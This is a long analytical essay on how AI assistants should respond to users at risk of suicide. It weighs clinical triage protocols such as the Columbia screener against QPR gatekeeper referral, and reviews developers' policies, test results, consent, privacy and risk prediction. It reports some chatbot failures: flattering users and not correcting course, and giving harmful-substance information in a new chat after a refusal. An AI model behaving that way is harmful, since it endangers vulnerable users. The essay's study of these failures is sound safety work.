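Supporters build on the objection that even a nonclinical assistant performs triage. When the subject changes in Nepal's script, for example, an assistant that chats about medieval history treats the danger as something that can wait, while one that returns to the user's safety treats it as more pressing than what the user wants to discuss. Even conditional advice contains a threshold that somebody chose, and supporters conclude that clinicians should choose it.

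The premise is right, but the conclusion needs more support. A protocol can also be wrong, and an assistant that follows it will repeat the same error with every user the error affects.

When an assistant follows a clinical triage protocol, someone can find its mistakes. Suppose an assistant tells a user at level 4, the most urgent, to get some sleep. If it was following a protocol, an investigator can check whether it misread an answer, skipped a question or correctly applied a bad rule. If it was improvising, the investigator has only a transcript and a guess about the model's training. *Suicide Risk Assessment using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, a clinical pathway from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, adds that standard definitions help clinicians and teams communicate, which would matter if an assistant ever handed a user over to a crisis counsellor.

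### Users who won't reach a clinician

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a model of psychiatric care in which people drop out at several points between distress and treatment: they may not recognise the problem, tell anyone, get a referral or find a service they can use. A crisis number helps only people who are ready to call it, and Saltz and Leibowicz add that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment.

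*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) reports a survey of 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. About a third had no access to a professional or peer at the time, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter didn't want to be a burden. Some had a regular therapist who wasn't available at that hour. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated with being told to call and eventually went to sleep.

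The survey was small, its respondents came through a mental health charity, and most were satisfied with the AI. Only four described themselves as actively suicidal when they turned to it, so for many of the others a helpline may not have been the obvious next step. Still, the survey shows that repeating a helpline number can fail even with people who want help. A fifth of the respondents went on to seek professional care, and nearly as many talked to a friend or relative.

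McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, make a similar argument about what they call "hard stops", where a chatbot refers the user to a hotline and goes no further. They accept that the referral may help, but think cutting the conversation short could be "a missed opportunity". When the conversation ends there, the chatbot gets no information about whether the user has a plan, whether anyone is with them, or why they might not call.

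The study tested whether three models could recognise a good reply. The researchers asked them to rate two possible clinician responses to each of 24 remarks by hypothetical patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to those of suicide experts than the ratings of most professional groups in earlier studies. ChatGPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the responses more generously than the experts did. These models date from 2024 and are long out of date. McBain and colleagues note that rating a response is different from holding the conversation.

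In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain recommends a sympathetic reply with a hotline number for a user who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, but says that people who need an emergency response shouldn't be left to a chatbot. This supports continuing the conversation more than it supports letting an assistant decide who is in an emergency.

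### How telephone triage works

Telephone triage is the closest model for what an assistant would do, since the person asking the questions can't see the patient. In the United States, nurses on advice lines commonly use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which are organised by symptom. The nurse picks the protocol for the caller's main complaint and asks first about signs that would require an ambulance, then about less urgent ones. The first "yes" determines the level of care the nurse recommends, though the nurse can choose a more urgent level if something else about the call is worrying.

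NHS 111, the telephone and online service for urgent medical problems in England, relies more heavily on its protocol. The health advisers who answer most calls are not clinicians. They read questions from software called NHS Pathways, which rules out life-threatening problems first and ends with a recommended next step and a time limit, such as speaking to a doctor within two hours. A linked directory finds a suitable local service that is open. Callers in a mental health crisis can choose an option to speak to specialist staff.

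NHS 111 is probably the best precedent for supporters, because it shows that someone without a clinical qualification can triage patients if clinicians have written the questions and rules. But a health adviser can hear the caller's voice, hand the call to a clinician and send an ambulance.

A language model can already do much of the questioning. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One part chooses the flowchart, another interprets the patient's answers, and a third words the replies. The system repeats a question until it gets a clear and relevant answer, then moves to the next. Liu and colleagues tested it on 37,200 simulated answers and found that it handled 99.1% of them acceptably.

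This figure is for single answers. If errors were independent, a patient who answered six questions would have about a 5% chance of encountering at least one. The system also picked the right flowchart on the first try in only about 85% of cases, so roughly one conversation in five would start on the wrong chart or go wrong later. Newer models may do better than the small one that Liu and colleagues used. Suicide screening doesn't require choosing among 100 charts, but the assistant must still decide when to start it. The test also measured whether the system followed the charts, not whether real patients would have received the right advice.

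### The Columbia screener, question by question

The short version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale has six questions. The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which distributes the scale, says that it is suitable for telephone use and requires no training or mental health experience. The questions and responses in the table follow the project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Primary Care* (2026). The risk levels come from Los Angeles County's *Columbia Suicide Severity Risk Scale* (2025), a guideline for emergency services, and from FPnotebook, a medical reference site.

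| Question | What the person has experienced | Level if yes | Suggested response in primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish in the past month to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up | Low | Mental health referral |
| 2 | Actual thoughts in the past month of killing themselves | Low | Mental health referral |
| 3 | Thoughts about how they might do it | Moderate | Mental health referral |
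| 4 | Suicidal thoughts with some intention of acting on them | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
| 5 | Working out the details of a plan, with the intention of carrying it out | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
| 6 | Ever doing, starting or preparing to do something to end their life | Moderate, or high if in the past three months | Referral, or consultation and precautions if in the past three months |

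Everyone answers questions 1, 2 and 6, but only people who say yes to question 2 answer questions 3 to 5. Question 6 applies to everyone because a person with no suicidal thoughts this month may still have made an attempt two months ago.

Questions 3 and 4 separate thinking about a suicide method from intending to act, since people may have thought about how they would kill themselves and be certain that they never would. The most serious answer determines the risk level, so any intention to act, even without a detailed plan, raises the result to high regardless of the other answers.

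The risk level alone doesn't determine what should happen next. On the primary care form, low and moderate results both lead to a referral, with no deadline. Under the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Emergency Department* (2026), staff should immediately notify a doctor or the mental health team if a patient answers yes to question 4 or 5. The project advises each service to adapt these steps to its own resources. A developer could therefore copy the questions, but would have to write most of the next steps itself, for a setting where no staff are present.

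The order of the questions also differs. Schmitt-Thompson telephone triage protocols begin with the worst possibilities, whereas the Columbia screener begins with the mildest. Starting with the mildest is a gentler way to raise the subject, and it works well when the person is sitting in a clinic. But chat users can leave at any time, and those who leave early will miss the most important questions.

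### The same questions in a chat

In an earlier example, a person wrote, "I'm so tired. I don't think I can keep doing this." In an invented continuation, the assistant says that it sounds exhausting and asks what "this" means. The person replies, "Everything," and the assistant decides to start the screener.

The assistant asks whether the writer has wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up, and the writer answers "lol who hasn't". A nurse could judge from the writer's face whether this was a joke, but the assistant has to ask again. This time the writer says "sometimes, yeah", which counts as a yes to question 1, so the result is low risk for now.

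The assistant then asks about actual thoughts of suicide, and the writer answers, "Not really." The form allows only yes or no, and an assistant that took this as a no would skip the next three questions, including the one about a plan. Liu's system would probably treat the answer as uncertain and stay on the same question. When the assistant does this and asks whether the writer has had such thoughts at all in the past month, the writer admits to having them most nights.

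The writer has also thought about how they might do it, which raises the result to moderate. The assistant doesn't need any details to score this answer. The writer says no to question 4, explaining that they couldn't do that to their sister.

An assistant following the Columbia protocol might ask a user about a suicide plan and get no answer for forty minutes. In a clinic, someone would go and check on a patient who stopped responding, but the assistant can't tell whether the user has fallen asleep, lost interest or come to harm. The Columbia forms have no rule for this, so a version for chat would need one.

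The writer then returns and apologises, saying they were writing a letter to their sister "for after". This contradicts their earlier denial that they intended to act. It also sounds like preparation, which counts as a yes to question 6, and because it happened tonight, the result is now high. When the assistant asks about the letter, the writer says to forget it because they were being dramatic. A clinician could speak to the sister or look at the writer's medical record. The assistant can do neither, so the safest rule is probably to keep the more serious answer.

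In an emergency department, staff would now notify a doctor and take steps to keep the writer safe. The assistant can urge the writer to call 988 or emergency services, suggest what to say, and ask whether the sister could come over. But if the writer closes the app, nobody else might know that their screener answers indicated an emergency.

### What faithful use would require

The assistant would have to ask about suicide directly. Nepal and colleagues found that 72.6% of chatbots' first replies asked about the user's safety, but "are you safe right now?" is a weaker question than any of the protocol's six questions, because someone can feel safe tonight and still plan to attempt suicide on Saturday. "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" is also ambiguous, because some people injure themselves without wanting to die.

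An assistant following a triage protocol would also have to ask again as the risk changes. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Frequent Screener* (2026) covers the time since the last contact instead of the past month, and begins with question 2. An assistant could use it when someone returns the next day or when a conversation becomes more worrying. It shouldn't rely only on noticing that change. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports research in which leading chatbots had become better at detecting overt suicidal intent but still struggled with subtle cues over longer periods.

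A recommendation is useful only if the service covers the user's area and is open. A user in Leeds can't rely on an American crisis number, or on a walk-in clinic that is closed at two in the morning. The assistant would therefore need to ask roughly where the user is and consult an up-to-date directory, as NHS 111 does.

Auditing the protocol would require a record of each question, the answer, how the model interpreted it and which rule produced the triage decision. The Columbia Lighthouse Project recommends building its questions into electronic health records, with alerts for high-risk answers. Clinicians read those records, but an assistant's developer would be storing accounts of people's suicidal thoughts, possibly with no clinician to read them. The developer would have to decide who may see the records and when to delete them.

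Escalation is the hardest requirement to meet. In a clinic, a high result prompts other staff to act. Without a similar escalation route, an assistant that identifies an emergency may only be able to give the user a phone number. It would need something like a live transfer to a crisis counsellor who can see what the user has already said. OpenAI's Trusted Contact partly meets this need, but only for users who named someone in advance.

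Developers might prefer a simpler design, like the one in *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which gave language models a clinician-written protocol with three levels called crisis, elevated and standard. In one version the researchers supplied the level for each post, and in another the model chose it from written criteria. Supplying the level makes it easier to tell a misjudgement of risk from a badly worded reply. But this protocol is applied to what a person has already written, without asking six questions first, so the result would depend heavily on how much they chose to reveal. The version with a supplied level told the model not to mention that level to the user. This spares users an alarming label and may avoid trouble with licensing law, but it also means they can't correct the level if it's wrong.

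### Does asking about suicide plant the idea?

Many health professionals worry that asking about suicide could make a patient more suicidal, according to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*. If they were right, an assistant that asked large numbers of people the Columbia questions could do great harm, especially since most of the people a classifier flagged would be false alarms.

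Research on asking people about suicide is reassuring. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. A later analysis by Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, though the reviewers wanted more good trials before ruling out harm.

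Gould and colleagues randomly assigned school students to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Those who saw the questions were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* adds that high-risk students who saw the questions were less distressed than those who didn't. This matters because the worry about asking is greatest for people who are already vulnerable.

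An assistant might also ask the same person about suicidal thoughts many times. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed patients through four weeks of repeated questions and found no overall worsening. A small number gave negative feedback, and an average can hide a few people who react badly. An assistant should therefore let users decline a question, and should notice if the questions are upsetting them.

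These studies make it hard to defend a rule that an assistant must never ask about suicide, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of a protocol. Research projects often have safeguards for participants who turn out to be in danger, as the European school study discussed in *Identifying Ethical Issues* did. An assistant may have nothing comparable. A question that does no harm in a study could still leave someone feeling abandoned if they answer yes and the assistant only gives them a phone number they have already refused to call.

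### Interrogation and concealment

Even harmless questions can be unwelcome. In Ajmani's survey, 44% of respondents had gone to the AI to vent, and six questions in a row might feel like an intake form to someone who wants to vent. Ajmani and colleagues are sceptical of crisis protocols that treat distress as a classification problem. They would prefer that the assistant prepare people to seek help, for instance by helping them work out whom to contact and what to say.

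A protocol can accommodate much of this. It has to specify what the assistant must find out, but the assistant can explain why it is asking, respond to each answer and leave room for the user to talk. This gentler approach takes longer, though, so more users will leave before question 4, which asks about intention. A developer could ask that question earlier, as a telephone protocol would, but then the assistant would no longer be using the Columbia screener as its makers tested it.

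A more serious objection is that people may hide suicidal thoughts because they have already decided to act, or because they fear the police or an involuntary hospital stay. If they answer no to every question, the screener gives no warning, and an assistant that trusts the result may drop a subject it would otherwise have pursued. Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians disagree about labelling people by risk at all, partly because someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned. A sensible protocol would raise the level of concern after worrying answers but would not treat reassuring ones as proof of safety.

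Supporters can reply that people hide things from clinicians too, and may be franker with a machine. A third of Ajmani's respondents chose AI because they feared human judgement. But that frankness may depend partly on believing that nothing will happen as a result. Some users will tell an assistant less if it can alert a relative or call for help, but without that ability, a high-risk result may not lead to any action.

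Developers could reduce this conflict by explaining, before the first question, who might see the answers and what could lead the company to contact someone. They could also ask for the user's consent before a transfer wherever possible. Some people would still stop talking at that point, but others might continue because they knew what to expect. A trial could measure how many would continue.

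## The middle course of recognising distress and referring without diagnosing

An assistant that follows a triage protocol can rate how serious the danger is, but may then have only a phone number to offer. On the middle view, the assistant should notice that someone may be suicidal, ask about it, and, rather than assess the danger in detail, press them to accept help from a person who can. Suicide prevention programmes already train members of the public to do this, and the main developers describe their assistants in similar terms.

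### Question, Persuade, Refer

The American psychologist Paul Quinnett first described Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) in 1995. By 2024 his organisation, the QPR Institute (2024), counted more than six million trained gatekeepers. The course is meant for people such as parents, teachers, coaches and police officers. It takes one to two hours, according to NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in a US register of prevention programmes.

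Quinnett compares QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) to CPR, in which a bystander keeps a patient alive until professionals take over. In a paper for the QPR Institute, he argues that at least one adult in four should learn the method, because the person most likely to prevent a suicide is someone the suicidal person already knows. Trainees, called gatekeepers, first learn to spot warning signs. Quinnett considers failure to recognise these signs one of the main obstacles to helping.

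The first step is to ask about suicide directly. If someone writes "I don't think I can keep doing this," the assistant might ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A gatekeeper may ask about intention as well as desire, but doesn't work through a scored list of questions.

The second step, persuading, means listening and then asking the person to accept help. Open Sky's *What is QPR?*, a guide from a community services organisation, says that QPR is not a form of counselling or treatment. If the writer won't call a crisis line because they fear the police, the gatekeeper might ask what help they would accept, or offer to ring their sister with them. Chatbots have been weak at this. Those that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked what was stopping a user from getting help.

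Referring can be as simple as giving someone a number to call, which is how *Brief gatekeeper training for suicide prevention in an ethnic minority population* measured it. Quinnett expects gatekeepers to also reduce the person's isolation, help put the means of suicide out of reach, and make sure the person gets to professional care. If the person reveals a plan, the gatekeeper's next job is to make it harder to carry out.

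The job is still much narrower than a clinician's. Hawgood, Woodward and colleagues (2021) say in *Gatekeeper Training and Minimum Standards of Competency* that community gatekeepers need to focus on "identify and refer" rather than on risk assessment and treatment. The Columbia screener gives different results for someone who wishes to be dead and someone with a detailed plan, but a QPR gatekeeper would refer both and let a professional decide what each person needs.

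### What the training achieves

People learn the method, at least for a while. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* describes a randomised trial by Wyman and colleagues (2008), in which QPR training produced a small gain in knowledge and a large gain in confidence. A 30-minute refresher several months later did not significantly increase knowledge. In all 13 studies of knowledge in *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours*, knowledge rose after training, but in one the gain had disappeared three months later.

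*Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* reports that participants answered 57% of knowledge questions correctly before the course, 70% straight after it and 69% at follow-up. But on a question about crisis intervention, the share of correct answers rose only from 27% to 33%, then fell to 28% at follow-up. More than 9,000 people took part in the Dutch study *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, and they rated their own knowledge and confidence much higher after the course, though people who have just finished a course may overrate what they learned.

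There is less evidence that training changes what people do. *Expanding the Question–Persuade–Refer (QPR) Evidence Base* reports that school staff became better at identifying suicidal students, especially if they were already talking to students about distress, but police officers' attitudes to prevention barely changed. Hawgood and colleagues, including Quinnett himself, concede that there is little evidence of an effect on suicide rates. One reason, according to *Suicidology Post Graduate Curriculum*, is that gatekeeper training is often part of a larger prevention programme, so researchers can't easily isolate its effect.

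These results only partly apply to AI assistants. People already confide in an assistant, which gives it the kind of access that seems to have helped school staff. Its training also won't fade in three months, though its developer may change its behaviour in the next version. But the studies mostly measured whether people became more willing and able to start a difficult conversation. They don't show whether someone will act on a chatbot's referral or how many deaths gatekeepers prevent.

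### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The rules described here come from the version published on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The company has since revised it, for example to add principles for users under 18, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) still calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

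Under these rules, the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should tell users that they are not alone and advise them to seek help immediately if they are in imminent danger. The same applies when someone only hints at suicide but the context strongly suggests a risk. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that people sometimes use to harm themselves. The assistant should respond to the user's distress without naming a shop.

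A separate OpenAI rule covers mental health conversations in general. The assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings, help them explore what they are going through and encourage them to consider more support. It shouldn't diagnose anyone or suggest particular medicines or therapies. It should also "never change or quit the conversation", which rules out the abrupt ending that critics of the nonclinical view fear.

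Neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override the rule on self-harm, which is at the "root" level. Both can change the rule against diagnosing, which is a "user"-level default.

For delusions, the assistant should accept the person's feelings without endorsing the belief. If a user remarks calmly that newscasters can read their thoughts, the assistant should ask whether the newscasters have ever said something unrelated. If the user is becoming stressed and wants to know why the newscasters are targeting them, the assistant should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and give crisis contacts in case they feel unsafe. OpenAI marks the first reply as flawed if the assistant gives it to the second user. The assistant diagnoses neither user, but it has to judge which one needs help sooner.

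OpenAI's sample replies only partly follow QPR. They urge the user to get help and say where to find it, but tend to leave out the direct question about suicide. The reply to the user who has lost their job says "if you're feeling like you might harm yourself" but doesn't ask whether they are. The reply to a user who says they might kill themselves offers sympathy and two crisis lines, but doesn't ask whether they are in danger tonight. The conditional wording spares people who were never in danger a direct question, but it also lets someone who is in danger avoid answering.

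### How well ChatGPT follows them

OpenAI turns these principles into detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. It uses them to train and test its models. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work in 2025, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the models' replies.

The company then tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. Automated graders found that 92% of the new model's replies complied with the taxonomy, compared with 27% for the version released in August 2025. On a similar set about suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. Because OpenAI chose conversations likely to go wrong, the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

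Clinicians saw a smaller improvement when they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, finding 39% fewer undesired replies in the mental health conversations and 52% fewer in those about suicide. In the automated evaluation for psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The gap is odd because GPT-4o should have been easier to improve on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The conversations may have differed, or the clinicians, who sometimes disagreed with one another, may have been stricter than the automated graders.

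These tests measure compliance with OpenAI's own guides. If a guide doesn't require the assistant to ask directly about suicide, a reply can pass without asking. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at their March 2026 workshop, which OpenAI hosted, broadly agreed that it isn't enough for AI companies to grade their own systems against their own criteria.

Long conversations are a particular weakness. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline at first but break its rules many messages later. By October, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

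OpenAI's safety summaries of May 2026 are meant to carry warning signs from one chat to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and they cover suicide, self-harm and threats to others. OpenAI reports that safe replies in its suicide and self-harm tests improved by 39% across separate conversations and by 50% within long ones. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

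The safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance, but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary about suicide could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later chat. A patient can often ask a clinic to correct its records, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a safety summary.

### Claude's banner and safety plan

In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations. The company trains Claude to respond with empathy and to encourage people to contact professionals and others they trust. In the consumer app, Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner that lists local crisis services from ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of helplines. The banner can appear even when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend.

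Many of the people who see the banner will therefore be in no danger. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* accepts this, saying the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. A low threshold makes sense because users can dismiss the banner, which then stays away for about two hours.

The support page also offers a digital safety plan, which users make without Claude on the website of Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. It takes about five minutes and doesn't require an account. Anthropic advises that a plan works best if people make it when they are feeling steadier, but many will first hear of it from a banner that appears when they are struggling. Someone who ignores the link then might still find the plan useful a week later, but they may need a reminder that it exists.

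Anthropic published test results in December 2025 for models it has since replaced. When a single message showed clear risk, its newest models at the time responded appropriately about 99% of the time. Across longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The longer tests checked, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so they are closer to the first step of QPR.

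The models were worse at changing course after flattering a user. When Anthropic had them continue older conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected itself appropriately only 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. The company attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since users sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive. Gatekeepers also have to be kind enough for a person to stay while disagreeing about whether that person needs help.

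Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an outside test, found that Claude responded well to signs of distress but didn't always stay as careful when a user opened a new chat. Testers used accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Claude is only for adults. When one tester said that nothing brought them joy, Claude linked this to earlier signs of distress, asked directly about self-harm, and asked whether they had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor. But testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could open another and get information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give.

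Common Sense Media also concluded that Claude can't reliably choose between giving information, listening supportively and guiding people to other help. Claude asked follow-up questions in most exchanges, even when the testers thought it should be getting the person to human care quickly. When one tester described psychosis and refused help, Claude said it would not keep engaging, and the testers praised it for this. Under OpenAI's rules, that would count as quitting the conversation. QPR has no direct guidance on this, because a human gatekeeper can usually bring in someone else before leaving.

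### Google and the other developers

Google has moved towards the middle view. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz described Gemini as redirecting high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. In April, Jones Bell and Richardson's *An update on our mental health work* (2026) announced a panel that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch. The panel stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so Google evidently expects the conversation to continue. The company has also trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* notes that the changes followed lawsuits alleging that chatbots from Google and its rivals lead users to self-harm.

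The table compares the developers' stated approaches. The last three rows describe approaches as of February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and these may have changed since.

| Developer | What the assistant should do | What else the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Show empathy, encourage human help, keep talking; no diagnosis | Safety summaries, human review, alerts to a chosen contact |
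| Anthropic | Show empathy, encourage human help; no diagnosis or therapy | Classifier, banner with helplines, link to a safety plan |
| Google | Encourage the user to seek help; don't confirm false beliefs | One-touch crisis panel that stays visible |
| Meta | Depends on who builds a product with its Llama models | A safety classifier that those builders can choose to use |
| xAI | Don't promote or facilitate self-harm | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent |
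| DeepSeek | No mention of self-harm in its terms of use | No public safety framework |

Similar policies can still produce different behaviour. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, Claude models mostly checked on the user's safety, while Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated the referral. Each did one part of a gatekeeper's job and neglected another.

### Is this really different from triage?

Critics from both sides could say that the middle course is itself a form of triage. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether a conversation shows a "serious safety concern" before they alert anyone. Under Anthropic's protocol, when a case reaches staff in other ways, such as through a report from another user, they use evidence-based methods to evaluate the "specificity and imminency" of the suicide risk. The Columbia screener's questions about method, intention and planning have a similar purpose.

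The companies' disclaimers don't strictly contradict these practices. Anthropic rules out diagnosis, therapy and treatment recommendations, and OpenAI tells its models to avoid diagnoses and specific treatments. Neither rules out judging how urgently someone needs help, and OpenAI's rule on imminent danger is hard to follow without doing so. But a user who reads that Claude doesn't diagnose may well assume that nobody at the company assesses risk either.

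Defenders reply that ordinary people do all of this without a licence. A teacher notices that a pupil has changed and asks why, a sister takes dangerous things out of the house, and friends who are frightened enough call the person's parents. Crisis lines also rely partly on volunteers, and Hawgood and colleagues note that the US lifeline has adopted standards for how its centres assess suicide risk.

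This answers the objection that only clinicians may do these things, but it is a weaker defence of doing them without a written method, because the crisis lines that let volunteers assess risk also give them standards to follow. A badly set threshold in ChatGPT will also misjudge every similar user until someone notices, whereas a teacher who misjudges a pupil makes one mistake. The law may also treat teachers and companies differently. In *QPR*, a training handout, Hendricks says that Good Samaritan laws "appear to protect" gatekeepers who step in to save a life, but it would be a stretch to assume that they also protect a company selling subscriptions.

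The gatekeeper comparison also fails on personal knowledge. Quinnett wants gatekeepers everywhere because friends and colleagues can see when someone isn't acting like themselves. A chatbot may have read months of a person's messages, but it has never seen that person on a good day at work, and it can't visit them at home.

The middle course seems most stable where users can turn down whatever the assistant offers, for example by leaving a question unanswered, dismissing a banner or closing a safety plan halfway through. If the assistant offers the same help to everyone who mentions suicide, it doesn't need to assess each person's risk precisely, and it can tell anyone who might act tonight to call emergency services. If the company decides to contact somebody itself, it has to separate serious cases from the rest. It then needs the written criteria, trained reviewers and checkable records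 that supporters of a protocol ask for.

A safety plan is a borderline case. Koko's version resembles a self-help worksheet, which the Illinois and Nevada laws allow if nobody presents it as therapy. If Claude asked the questions itself, suggested coping steps and revised the plan each week, its work would be closer to a clinician's. A Nevada court might well find that its developer had "specifically programmed" it to do that work.

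### Consent and privacy in alerts

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature requires consent from both the user and the contact. An adult user names one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week, and either of them can end the arrangement. When ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be alerted, it also suggests how the user could approach the contact themselves. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, welcomed the feature in OpenAI's announcement because users choose the person in advance. The feature fits his association's earlier advice to the public not to rely on chatbots for therapy, because an alert brings in another person.

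Choosing a contact in advance also has a practical advantage. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts. They told her team they would like to name a contact while they were thinking clearly, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

But few users may know that they can. When an NPR producer signed up for ChatGPT, nothing in the process mentioned the feature. When she asked the voice version about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that those who most need a contact may also be reluctant to name one, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a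 burden.

OpenAI could reach more people without giving up consent by asking every adult to name an emergency contact at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery does. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Alerting relatives without permission would reach still more people, but it could be dangerous for anyone whose family is part of the problem, and some users would stop mentioning suicide once they learned of it.

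Even with consent, an alert requires OpenAI's reviewers to read what may be the most private conversation of someone's life. Withholding the transcript from the contact protects the user, but the contact then cannot tell whether to ring tomorrow or drive over now. OpenAI could let users choose in advance how much an alert reveals, so someone who trusts a sister completely could let her see more.

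OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI should break confidentiality in an emergency, as clinicians sometimes must. A clinician usually knows who the patient is and can try to arrange a gentler response first. If a company that knows only an email address and a few messages called the police, it would often be sending armed officers to a user's home on much weaker evidence.

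Privacy also depends on what the company keeps. Common Sense Media criticised Anthropic for extending its retention of conversations from 30 days to five years, and for training its models on them unless users opt out. Someone who mentions suicide to an assistant is unlikely to have checked the settings first.

Anthropic passes nothing from Claude to Koko or the crisis lines. This is good for privacy, but people who have spent an hour explaining themselves to Claude must start again with a stranger. Participants in the March workshop thought that the problem of connecting users to human help more warmly was still largely unsolved. The assistant could partly remedy this by helping the person write a few sentences about what has happened, which they could read to the counsellor or delete.

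## Whether risk screening and crisis lines help people

An assistant's referral, however warm, helps someone only if the service they reach works. Clinicians have scored patients for suicide risk for decades, using questions an assistant might also ask, and researchers who tracked what happened to those patients found that the scores predict poorly who will die. The results for crisis lines look better, although most studies of them have no control group.

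### Forecasting suicide

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies that followed people over time to see who would become suicidal, attempt suicide or die by it. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in 50 years. But few of the studies combined several risk factors. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 article on how unpredictable suicidal behaviour is, objects that no therapist would judge a patient on one or two factors.

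Even scales that combine risk factors predict suicidal behaviour poorly. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of psychological scales and biological tests. Of the patients rated high-risk, 5.5% later died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves. In the better studies, 16.1% harmed themselves. Most of these patients were already in psychiatric care or had recently harmed themselves, so the same instruments would raise far more false alarms among the general public.

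*Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, a British study of 3,962 people who had harmed themselves, shows that a scale can fail by flagging too many people or by missing those who go on to die. Eighteen of the participants died by suicide within six months. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule rated only two of the 18 as low-risk, but it did so by also rating about nine in ten of the survivors as moderate or high-risk. The modified SAD PERSONS scale flagged far fewer people, but it rated 15 of the 18 as low-risk and none as high-risk.

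*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies covering 35 million records, concluded that the algorithms were no better than the older scales. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Between 6% and 17% of those flagged had the outcome that the algorithm was meant to predict. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias. The algorithms mostly used health records, so a model that reads someone's own words might do better, but that would need to be demonstrated.

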